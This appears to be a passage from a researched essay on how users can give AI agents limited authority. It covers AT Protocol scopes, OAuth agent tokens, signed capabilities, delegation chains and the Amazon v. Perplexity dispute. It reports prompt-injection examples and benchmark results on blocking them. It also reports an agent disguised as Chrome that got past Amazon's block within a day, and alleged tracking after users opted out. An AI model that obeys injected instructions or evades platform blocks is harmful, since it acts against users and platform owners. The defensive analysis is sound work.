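|---|---|---|
| Verifiable identity | DIDs and signed repositories | Whether the account holder may act for an organisation |
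| A shared record of who published what | Signed repositories | Whether old versions survive, and whether a deal is valid |
| Common formats | Published definitions of each record type | What the terms mean commercially |
| Links to exact content | Strong references | Whether the linked record is still available |
| Finding participants, including late arrivals | Public profiles and indexes | Complete coverage and an agreed order of events |
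| Control over access and release | None for individual records | Confidentiality |

Eberhardt and Habiba acknowledge that they wrote the requirements and chose the protocol themselves, so the close fit is not an independent test.

In one invented example, an airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a disruption. In the simplest version, one hotel offers 120 rooms at 640 UAE dirhams (AED) each. The airline proposes AED 560, and the hotel replies with a final offer of AED 600. The airline's acceptance contains a strong reference to the AED 600 offer, so nobody can later present it as an acceptance of the AED 640 offer.

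The reference doesn't show that the airline's agent could spend AED 72,000 (120 rooms at AED 600 each), or that the hotel had 120 rooms free. The design therefore places a gateway in each company, outside the agents' control. The airline's gateway checks the agent's authority and reserves the money before it publishes the acceptance, and the hotel's gateway allocates the rooms before it publishes a confirmation. If the confirmation is late, the airline keeps the money reserved, since the hotel may already have committed the rooms.

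Confidentiality becomes a problem when three hotels compete. Each should see its own negotiation, but not the rival offers, the airline's total budget or the number of rooms still unfilled. The design gives each hotel a separate restricted channel, and only the airline has the private record that links the three deals. Each hotel therefore sees the same evidence as it would in an ordinary exchange of signed messages. The shared record may still help inside the airline, for example when an auditor later has to reconstruct the decision.

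Restricting access to the records doesn't control what an agent reveals in a message. If the airline offers one hotel 560 because a rival has offered 580, the first hotel can infer something about the rival's offer from the lower price. A filter that allows only permitted fields would let the message through, because price is a permitted field.

Eberhardt and Habiba built the part that carries conversations and ran it in a test environment with a single operator. The gateways and confidentiality controls exist only as designs. Their checks on a simplified model showed that the airline could overspend if they removed the budget control, which supports the need for that control but not the value of the AT Protocol. They did not test resistance to prompt injection or measure whether shared records work better than signed messages with the same controls. The study is good evidence of what the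 protocol lacks, but much weaker evidence that companies would gain from using it.

The standard will probably not close the confidentiality gap, because the IETF charter excludes non-public data from the working group's task. If Alice's agent recorded her approval as an ordinary signed record, anyone could read that she was removing posts about her job.

### What still depends on directories and hosts

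On a centralised platform, the operator supplies all of these facts. Alice's agent can ask which account owns a post, which version is current and who runs the club's account, but it has to trust the operator's answers. Those answers may well be right, and the operator's login gives the agent a secure connection to their source, but the agent has no separate evidence that would reveal an error. Singh and colleagues make a similar complaint about moderation on centralised platforms, where outsiders can't validate the figures operators publish about their own systems. On Bluesky, the researchers could follow each labelled post's DID to its host and fetch the post.

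The AT Protocol moves some of this trust to the directory. A dishonest DID PLC directory can't forge an operation without a rotation key, but it could reject valid operations or withhold information about an account. If a DID's history has split into two branches, as it would after Alice's recovery from the thief, the directory could also serve the wrong branch. Anyone who has the full log can detect this by applying the recovery rules, but an agent that fetches only the current document would miss it.

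A host can mislead an agent even when every signature is valid. It could serve an older commit whose signature is still valid under the current key, and an agent with no newer copy might not notice. A host that holds the signing key could also add a post that Alice never wrote, and the post would pass all six steps of the check. AT Protocol's *Protocol Overview* assumes that a host may fail at any time, and describes the goal of letting users move to a new host without the old one's help. Alice can do that if she has her own rotation key and a copy of her data.

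Until Alice moves, her agent needs the host's cooperation to delete anything. Proving that a post belongs to her account doesn't delete it, so the agent has to send the host a request. The host decides whether to accept the request based on the credential the agent presents.

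## How does a user give an agent limited authority?

The credential Alice gives her agent limits what it can do, however she words her request and whatever the planner proposes. She could give it her password, which lets it do everything she can, or a credential as narrow as permission to delete one post within the next 30 seconds.

| What Alice gives the agent | Whom the platform sees | What the platform can limit | How Alice takes it back |
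|---|---|---|---|
| Her password or a logged-in browser | Alice | Nothing beyond her own rights | Changes the password or ends the session |
| A token with scopes | Alice and the app | Operations and types of data | Ends that app's access |
| A token that names user and agent | Alice and the agent | The same, with separate rules for each agent | Ends that agent's access |
| A structured request | Alice, the agent and the operation she approved | Objects, amounts and conditions | Cancels that approval |
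| A signed capability | Depends on who checks it | One action, its lifetime and the number of uses | Revokes the capability, if the checker hears of it |

### Passwords and browser sessions

When an agent impersonates Alice with her password, the platform has no separate identity for the agent that it could limit. Browser agents, which click buttons and fill in forms on ordinary web pages, create the same problem even without the password, because the platform can hardly tell their clicks from the user's. These agents bypass the controls that platforms have built into their programming interfaces, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards.

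In Web Bot Auth, one proposed remedy, the agent's software signs each web request with a key that identifies the company running the agent. A website could then admit known agents and block anonymous bots. But the signature would not show what Alice had allowed the agent to do.

### Scopes on the AT Protocol

The AT Protocol shows how far scopes can narrow a grant. Under AT Protocol's *Permissions* specification, an agent that only needs to delete Bluesky posts can request this scope:

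`repo:app.bsky.feed.post?action=delete`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `repo` | Write access to the account's public repository |
| `app.bsky.feed.post` | The collection, or type of record, here Bluesky posts |
| `?action=delete` | The permitted operation; without this part, the agent could also create and update posts |

The string doesn't name an account, because it applies to whichever account approves it. Alice would approve it once from her own account and once from the club's.

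This permission would stop a hijacked agent from posting a scam in Alice's name, but not from deleting all her posts. The agent also couldn't restore a post it deleted by mistake, because that would require permission to create posts.

A `repo` permission has only two parameters, the collection and the action, so it can limit an agent to certain types of record but not to particular posts. Alice can't use it to let an agent delete only posts from before 2020, or only the three posts on the planner's list. A newer AT Protocol guide also describes permissions for Spaces, which are areas with their own members, such as a forum. These can limit an agent to one Space, but within that Space they still can't limit it to single records, only to types of record.

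A full-featured app may need dozens or hundreds of permissions, and few users would read such a list carefully. The AT Protocol therefore lets developers publish permission sets, which bundle related permissions under a readable title. Bluesky's `app.bsky.authCreatePosts` is for apps that only publish posts, while `app.bsky.authFullApp` covers posts, settings and subscriptions.

Permission sets can grow after the user has approved them. An access token's permissions stay fixed for its lifetime of 15 to 30 minutes, but when the app fetches its next token, the host may add new permissions from the updated set without the user's approval. A set can only contain permissions from its own family of record types and services, which limits its growth. Even so, a user who approves `app.bsky.authFullApp` partly relies on Bluesky's future choices. Alice's agent needs only one permission, so it should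 request that permission instead of a set, as the guide recommends for apps with few needs.

### A token that names the agent

With an ordinary token, an AT Protocol host knows which app is calling, because every app has a web address as its identifier. Everyone who uses the same agent service may share that identifier, though. The `act` field, from the token exchange standard that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues wrote, can identify the particular agent. A token for Alice's agent might contain these fields:

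```
"sub": "4417",
"act": { "sub": "agent-71.example" },
"scope": "repo:app.bsky.feed.post?action=delete"
```

The outer `sub` identifies Alice's account and `act` identifies the agent. The platform can now log "agent 71, for Alice", apply a stricter rate limit to the agent than to her, or block this agent without affecting her other apps. But adding `act` doesn't narrow the scope, so agent 71 can still delete all of her posts.

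The user also needs to know which agent she is approving. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes a `requested_actor` parameter that identifies the agent when the app asks for the user's consent. The agent then proves its identity with an `actor_token` before the server issues the access token. Thilina and Dissanayaka last revised the draft in August 2025, and it has since expired. The expiry doesn't affect the `act` field, which is part of a finished standard.

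### Asking for a particular operation

Another OAuth extension, RFC 9396, lets an app describe the operation it is requesting in a structured field called `authorization_details`. A platform could define a request type for deleting a post, with fields for the post's address and content identifier, so that Alice's approval would cover only the version she saw.

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this field to carry a small program that tests each request. In its example, an agent may add an item to a shopping cart if the item costs no more than $50. The server that issues the token shows the user a description of the operation, and the token then carries a signed record of what she saw and how she confirmed it. The shop runs the test again whenever the agent uses the token. If a scope is also present, the agent cannot act outside it.

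Someone still has to turn the user's words into a rule that a computer can check, and the meaning can change in the process. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) gives an example. The user says "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night". The confirmation screen offers to add items under $50 during a promotion that ends at 23:59. The sample rule sent with the request checks only that a transaction's amount is at most 50. It doesn't mention the cart, the date or the number of items, so an agent could satisfy it while doing something the user never saw on the screen. The shop enforces this rule rather than the user's words, though the signed record would help to settle a later dispute.

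Exact requests also mean more questions for the user. If Alice had 300 old posts about her job and got a prompt for each, she would probably start pressing "approve" without reading. South calls this consent fatigue and suggests that users set limits in advance and be asked again only when an action looks unusual. An existing standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets the system send such a question to the user's phone while the agent continues other work. Alice might approve the whole list at once and answer separately about the club's post.

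### Signed capabilities

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, apply Hardy's idea of a capability to each tool call. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed token, which they write as

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩.

For the first post on Alice's list, the token might contain these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Alice's agent |
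|---|---|---|
| j | Token identifier | 58213 |
| u | Agent | The executor |
| a, r | Action and resource | Delete; the address of the first post |
| i | Declared intent | Remove old posts |
| s | Session | Today's task |
| θ | Agent's trust score | 0.8 |
| q, e | Times of issue and expiry | 10:00:00 and 10:00:30 |
| b | Number of calls allowed | 1 |
| P | Capabilities the agent must already hold | Read the post |
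| G | Groups used to block dangerous combinations | Destructive actions |
| ρ | Reference to the logged decision | Entry 902 |

The engine issues a token only if all seven of its conditions hold:

1. The agent is not in a sandbox, where it has no authority.
2. The policy lists the capability.
3. The sensitive arguments come from acceptable sources.
4. The policy permits the declared intent.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
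6. The agent already holds the prerequisite capabilities.
7. The new capability would not complete a forbidden combination.

A separate gateway then checks the token before passing the call to the tool. The platform behind the tool may still receive an ordinary access token and no information about the capability, so the protection works only if the agent has no other way to reach the platform.

The third condition addresses prompt injection. If a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, the engine refuses because the recipient's name comes only from untrusted text. It would allow the same recipient if the user had named them. In Alice's case, this condition could stop the agent from deleting a post whose address somebody had planted in a reply. The agent would still need the ownership check, because this condition would probably not protect the stranger's post. That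 post's address came from the platform's own search results, which a policy might reasonably trust.

Each refusal also lowers the agent's trust score, by default multiplying it by 0.7. Three in a row take the score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its write access after the second refusal and goes into the sandbox after the third. A planner that included three strangers' posts by mistake could stop Alice's whole task, which may be a sensible response to such a poor list.

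Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, which has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and on InjecAgent, which has 1,054 attacked cases.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
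| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

These reductions are large, but each figure comes from a single run with GPT-5.4's reasoning turned off. Suresh and Gao fixed the AgentDojo policies before testing and included no rules that matched particular attacks. However, they wrote the policies by hand with access to the descriptions of the user tasks, and a company that deploys an agent won't have a list of everything its users will ask.

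A comparison with Progent, a rival system in which the model writes a policy for each task, suggests how large this advantage may be. Using GPT-4o on AgentDojo without attacks, Progent completed 68.04% of tasks and AgentCap completed 78.35%. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because they did not cover an argument in the call.

AgentCap also blocked some legitimate work. Without attacks, it reduced task completion by 3.1 to 7.2 percentage points on AgentDojo and by 5.9 to 11.7 points on InjecAgent. The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o either were aimed only at changing the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent, or used arguments and data fields that the policy had left unprotected. Handwritten policies can also be too strict. A checking program found that two conflicting rules in one customer-service policy made it impossible to delete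 a customer.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

If the planner hands part of Alice's task to another agent, that agent may receive less authority than the planner has, but never more. Security engineers call this attenuation. Suresh and Gao allow a child token τ′ from a parent token τ only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d,

where d is the number of further times an agent may delegate the authority. The action and resource stay the same, while the number of calls and the lifetime can only stay level or shrink. A parent with five calls and 60 seconds left could give its child one call and 20 seconds.

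*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) also lets each agent narrow the list of resources. It uses Nostr, a network of servers that relay signed messages. Anyone who receives a request can verify it by following the signed delegations back to the person who started the chain. At each step, the verifier checks that the capabilities, resources, actions and lifetime have not grown, and that the recipient of one delegation signed the next. The verifier also checks that the chain is not too long and contains no loop.

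The design has a weakness, which Larsen and Moghaddam disclose. An empty list of resources means "unrestricted", but an empty set is also a subset of every other set. Suppose that Alice limits the planner to her own account, 4417. The planner delegates to a second agent with an empty list, which then delegates to a third agent with access to the club's account, 9020. The verifier compares only neighbouring steps:

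∅ ⊆ {4417} passes, and {9020} passes because ∅ means "unrestricted".

The third agent now has access that Alice never gave the planner. A verifier could prevent this by comparing every step with the original grant, or by rejecting empty lists after the first step.

Under the token exchange standard, an agent asks a central server for a token with narrower permissions. This takes time but gives the server a record of every delegation. Other token formats, such as macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent narrow a token without contacting the server. The issuer then may not know who holds the narrower tokens, so South considers revocation across chains of delegation largely unsolved. He suggests capping the number of operations each token allows, which limits the damage when a revocation arrives late.

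### The overlap rule

Even a carefully narrowed token can allow more than it should, because Alice may lack a right that the token covers or the task may not need it. Let U be the set of actions Alice may perform, G the set that the agent's grant covers, and T the set that the task needs. The agent's effective authority is

E = U ∩ G ∩ T.

Suppose that G consists of permission to delete any post on Alice's account or the club's.

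| Proposed action | In U? | In G? | In T? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old post on Alice's account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete her holiday post from yesterday | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change her profile picture | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delete the club's post while she is an administrator | Yes | Yes | If she confirms | If she confirms |
| Delete the club's post after her removal | No | Yes | If she confirms | No |
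| Delete the stranger's post | No | No | No | No |

An ordinary AT Protocol token would let the agent delete the holiday post, because the post is on Alice's account. The host has a record of U and G for that account, but not of T. The limit has to come from a structured request that the platform can interpret, or from an enforcement point in front of the agent's tools. If the planner supplied T, an error in its list would become part of the limit.

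Removing Alice changes U but not G. If she approved the agent while logged in as the club, the token's `sub` field contains 9020, and the token may contain nothing that identifies her. The host would then have no reason to connect the token with her role.

South notes that OAuth was designed for individual users, and found no popular protocol for an agent that several people share. Suppose the club puts an agent in its group chat, where Alice may delete posts and a volunteer may only write them. If the agent has the club's full powers, the volunteer can ask it to delete a post, which makes it a confused deputy. To prevent this, the agent would have to use the authority of whoever made each request, and keep track of who requested what when several people contribute to one task.

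### Credentials that other services can check

An access token usually works only with the service it was issued for. A delegation credential would let an agent show its authority to services it hasn't used before. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which the user signs a statement that identifies the agent, describes its abilities and lists what it may do. A service can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that this person gave the agent the permissions it needs.

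South and colleagues give an invented example of why a service might need information about an agent's abilities. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a routine caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credentials had described the agent as text-only, the portal could have requested human review.

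A user could sign such a credential with their DID. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent have its own DID, with a time-limited delegation that connects it to a responsible human. This connection matters because, under the paper's assumed threat model, an attacker can register valid DIDs at almost no cost. The proposed system also records fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour, so that a service could notice if somebody replaced the model.

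On the AT Protocol, Alice could publish a delegation as a signed record, but the *Permissions* specification defines no format for one. *ATProto as Agent Identity Infrastructure* (Filae, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent, reports the same gap, but it is a weak source because it also describes the basic `atproto` scope as full write access, whereas the official guide describes it as proof of identity only. If developers agreed on a format, a narrow scope would stop the agent from publishing its own approval, because permission to delete posts doesn't cover creating a delegation record.

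Checking such credentials can be fast. Larsen and Moghaddam's prototype verified a chain of four delegations in 0.062 milliseconds without contacting any server, and a revocation typically reached all three relays in their local test network within 337 milliseconds. But a verifier that works offline from a saved copy won't see the revocation, so it is hard to combine offline checking with fast revocation. Dishonest relays could also show different messages to different verifiers, and the design can't always detect this.

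### The state of the standards

Most of these ideas are still proposals. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless renewed.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Thilina and Dissanayaka | User consent for a named agent | Internet-Draft, expired |
| Liu and colleagues, operation authorisation | A signed record of the operation the user approved | Internet-Draft of March 2026, with a stated expiry date of 17 September 2026 |
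| Liu and colleagues, integration framework | A way to combine several OAuth extensions | Internet-Draft of July 2026, expires 7 January 2027 |
| South and colleagues | Delegation credentials based on OAuth | Research proposal |
| Ramil and colleagues | Agent DIDs with a link to a responsible human | Formal model |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Signed delegation chains without a central server | Working prototype |

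*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST released this concept paper as a draft in February 2026 to gather comments, so it sets no requirements for developers yet. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project page now offers a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

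In its blog post on the responses, NIST argues that identity systems have had many of these problems for decades, which is a reason to build on existing standards. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the concept paper is mainly about agents inside organisations. An employer can set one policy for all its systems, but Alice's agent has to use platforms that neither she nor the agent's maker controls.

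### When the user changes her mind

Users often change their instructions partway through a task. Suppose Alice has approved deleting two posts, her own and her club's, and then writes, "Leave the club out of it". If the agent relies on her earlier approval, it will delete the club's post, which she now wants to keep. If it discards both approvals, it will have to ask again about her own post, although she hasn't changed her mind about it.

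Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, propose a record that tracks which approvals depend on which facts and instructions. Each item has a version number, and when one changes, the system rechecks only the items that depend on it. In their example, a user sets a price limit ℓ of $100 for a flight, and the airline quotes a price p of $80. The payment v depends on both, so

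auth(v) = avail(v) × b(v) × auth(ℓ).

Here avail(v) is 1 if the payment uses the current versions of both items, b(v) is 1 if p ≤ ℓ, and auth(ℓ) is 1 if the user's limit is still in force. If the price rises to $120, the old payment is out of date and avail(v) drops to 0. Once the system recalculates the payment, avail(v) returns to 1 but b(v) is 0, so the payment still lacks authority. The system then asks the user about the extra $20 and does not change her other approvals.

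Alice's new instruction would withdraw approval for the club's post and keep the approval for her own. If she added "and delete my reposts too", the agent would need a wider grant, because reposts are a different type of record on Bluesky. It would ask only for permission to delete reposts.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks with a simulated customer. The agents made at least one unsafe change in 75 of 492 runs without the system and in 8 of 492 runs with it. Two AI reviewers judged which changes were unsafe, and a human settled their disagreements.

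The evidence that selective updating caused the improvement is weaker. In the airline tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash safely completed 80% with the full system and 70% when every change cancelled all earlier approvals and the agent asked for everything it lacked, a difference of five tasks. With each of the other two models, one of the simpler versions matched the full system's rate of safe completion.

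Wang and colleagues got clearer results from a scripted test. When the system could ask for up to four missing items, it completed 91.7% of cases safely, compared with 37.5% when every change cancelled all approvals. Reusing old approvals led to unsafe actions in 702 cases. Because the test was built around changes to permissions and facts, it shows that the mechanism works but not how often users would need it.

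The system treats a user's limits differently from the rules of the business. If a price exceeds the user's limit, the agent can ask her to raise it. If an airline's rules forbid a change, the system blocks it without asking her, because she can't override those rules.

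## Is the user's permission enough, or must the platform agree too?

A user can permit an agent to act for her, but she can't give the platform's separate permission for agents to make requests. The platform's rules can forbid a particular action, such as a change to an airline booking, or forbid agents altogether.

An access token usually reflects permission from both the user and the platform. Alice approves the agent, and the platform's server then decides whether to issue the token. A browser agent working in Alice's logged-in session skips the platform's decision, and the platform may not know the agent is there. A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has become the leading test of whether skipping that decision matters in US law.

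### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads pages like any other browser. When the user sets a task, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next.

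The companies had already clashed over an earlier product. According to Kaba's (2025) *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store unless the two companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon says, it found Comet working inside customers' own accounts while presenting itself as Google Chrome. According to Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours.

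Kaba demanded in the letter that Perplexity identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity replied that an agent inherits its user's permissions. It also said that users' credentials stayed on the users' own machines and never reached its servers (Insurance Journal, 2025).

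Amazon had a helpful precedent in a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their credentials. Mondaq notes that no court had yet applied that reasoning to AI agents.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet* points out that she treated the user's permission and Amazon's as separate requirements. Her order would have barred Perplexity's agents from password-protected parts of Amazon and made the company destroy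 data it had collected there. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it could take effect as planned on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges overturned the injunction. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the user is the person who accesses Amazon.

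The technical design mattered to this conclusion. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), a digital rights group and its allies supporting Perplexity told the court that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges found this consistent with both companies' descriptions. They held that receiving screenshots and returning instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers.

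The appeal court did not have to decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's, because if Perplexity had accessed nothing, there was no access for Amazon to authorise. The ruling removed the injunction without rejecting Chesney's distinction between the two permissions.

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing. It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). It also claimed that the judges had applied the wrong standard of review (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September.

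Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*. By 1 December the judge had narrowed the suit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, though Amazon must still prove them.

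### What the appeal ruling settles

The August ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes. The ruling was narrow. To keep its injunction, Amazon had to show that it was likely to win, and the judges found that, on the evidence gathered so far, it was not.

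| Question | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Did Perplexity "access" Amazon under the CFAA? | Probably not, on this record |
| Does the Californian law give a different answer? | Probably not, for the same reason |
| May Amazon's terms forbid customers to use agents? | The ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate its users' access by contract |
| May Amazon block agents technically? | Nothing in the ruling makes Amazon admit them |
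| Could Perplexity be liable under other law, such as tort? | The judges expressly left this open |
| Could a user be liable? | Open |
| What if the provider's own servers visit the site? | The judges had no such case before them |

Rijo therefore goes too far in writing that Amazon "cannot rely on" computer crime laws against agents on a shopper's own machine. Amazon could still produce new evidence about how Comet works. The last row could also matter to many products, because an agent that runs a browser in its maker's data centre connects to the platform from the maker's computers. The maker would then find it harder to argue that only the user had access.

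If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, and Amazon has forbidden agents, Amazon might pursue the user. The judges read the statute narrowly partly because they worried about exposing ordinary people to criminal liability. But a footnote in their decision preserves Amazon's power to set terms for its users. In comments added to McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against its users.

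Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. On his reading, the brokers operated the software, while RMG helped relay their requests through many network addresses, which made the requests harder to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. A company can thus lose on other legal grounds even when its customers operate the software, and the help it gives them may decide the case.

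Amazon has already used two of the methods that the ruling left available, technical blocking and contract terms. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. According to Constantin, shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup that said an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon did not need a ruling on hacking law to impose the block.

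### The case for a right to delegate

Even if the law lets platforms refuse agents, users might have a good argument that platforms shouldn't. The argument has three premises.

1. Alice is entitled to perform a certain action on the platform.
2. A person entitled to perform an action may choose the instrument she performs it with.
3. The agent is such an instrument, and it stays within her rights and her instructions.

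Alice may therefore act through the agent without asking the platform for anything more. Perplexity uses similar reasoning when it compares Amazon to a platform that tries to stop people from hiring assistants.

The platform answers the first premise by saying that Alice has only the entitlement it gave her. She accepted terms when she opened the account, and those terms may allow her to shop or post only in person. A store also designs its pages for commercial purposes. Kaba says in the letter that Amazon spent billions on pages that guide each customer using reviews, delivery speed and past purchases, and that Comet may miss the best price or the chance to add an item to an existing delivery.

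Perplexity answers that Amazon is protecting its advertising. In a statement quoted by *The Indian Express*, Perplexity said that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising". The two explanations can both be true, since the same page can help a customer and show her advertising. Amazon also has a competing interest, because it was developing its own shopping agents when it sued. Scot Wingo, an analyst quoted in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), thinks that Amazon wants to be "the front door" of online shopping rather than its back end.

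A worse delivery option is a weak reason to override Alice's choice, because it mostly affects her and she can stop using the agent. The contractual argument is stronger, but it would justify a wide range of bans. Few people negotiate or read a website's terms, and a platform that can put any condition in them can forbid an agent merely for comparing prices. Goldman fears that such barriers would create legal risks in everyday activities. He accepts that operators need some power to refuse access to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more than they need.

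The second premise is plausible for a keyboard or a password manager. Perplexity's comparison was with Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. But some instruments change how an action affects other people. Alice might take an hour to delete 300 posts by hand, while an agent could send the requests in a few seconds. If many users did this at once, the load could slow the service for people who had never used an agent. Speed also affects fraud detection, because a burst of deletions can look like the work of someone who has stolen Alice's password.

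Those who favour delegation can answer that the platform should regulate behaviour rather than the tool used. A limit of 50 deletions a minute protects the servers whether the deletions come from an agent, a script or a person. Server load is also a hypothetical problem in this dispute, because Kaba doesn't complain of it in the letter, which instead describes the cost of finding and blocking Comet.

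A broad ban on tools that act for users would affect much more than shopping agents. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* argues that Amazon's theory would cover any digital tool that automates a task with the user's consent, not just AI. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), which introduces a brief to the appeal court, warns that the theory would deter journalism and research in the public interest. These objections concern the use of an anti-hacking law, and they have less force against a platform that limits only its own service.

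The third premise is the hardest to defend given current agents. Kaba cites reports that Comet is vulnerable to prompt injection. If such an attack succeeds, the platform may have to restore the account, refund the purchase and deal with the other people affected. A human assistant can also be deceived, but the same hidden text could deceive thousands of copies of an agent on the same day.

An agent's maker also has its own interests. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that users sued Perplexity in November 2026, alleging that its Comet browser collected the addresses of sites they visited after they had switched that collection off. No court has ruled on the claim. If the allegation is true, the software went beyond its users' instructions even when nobody was attacking it.

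Other people's privacy is a further difficulty. Suppose Alice asks an agent to find a complaint in her club's private messages. An agent built like Comet would send screenshots of them to its maker's servers. The members who wrote the messages expected the club's administrators to read them, and Alice can't consent to a new recipient on the members' behalf. A platform may reasonably object to a tool that routinely shares such messages, even though no platform can stop Alice from pasting them into a chatbot herself.

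The dispute can also be expressed with the overlap rule, under which an agent's authority consists of what the user may do (U), what she granted (G) and what the task needs (T). Platforms want to add a fourth set P, the actions they accept from agents:

E = U ∩ G ∩ T ∩ P.

Under a full right to delegate, P would contain everything in U, so it would not restrict the agent any further. Under Amazon's position, the platform may choose any P, including an empty one. A compromise would let the platform leave an action out of P only to protect its systems or other people. The platform could then slow Alice's deletions or keep agents out of private messages, but it couldn't exclude an agent for ignoring advertisements. This seems to accommodate the platform's best reasons, although someone would have to judge whether a stated security reason was genuine.

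Amazon's spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compares shopping agents to food delivery apps. She says the apps respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part, and that agents should do the same for shops. The comparison fits a company that sells goods from many shops under its own brand, but it fits less well when a customer has an agent use her existing account.

### What identification would add

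Under any of these views, the platform has to know that it is dealing with an agent. The simplest way to tell it is with a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser to each site. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

With such a label, a platform could block a version of an agent with a known security flaw and know which company to contact when something went wrong. As with a token that names the agent, the platform could also set separate speed limits for the agent and distinguish the agent's actions from Alice's in its log.

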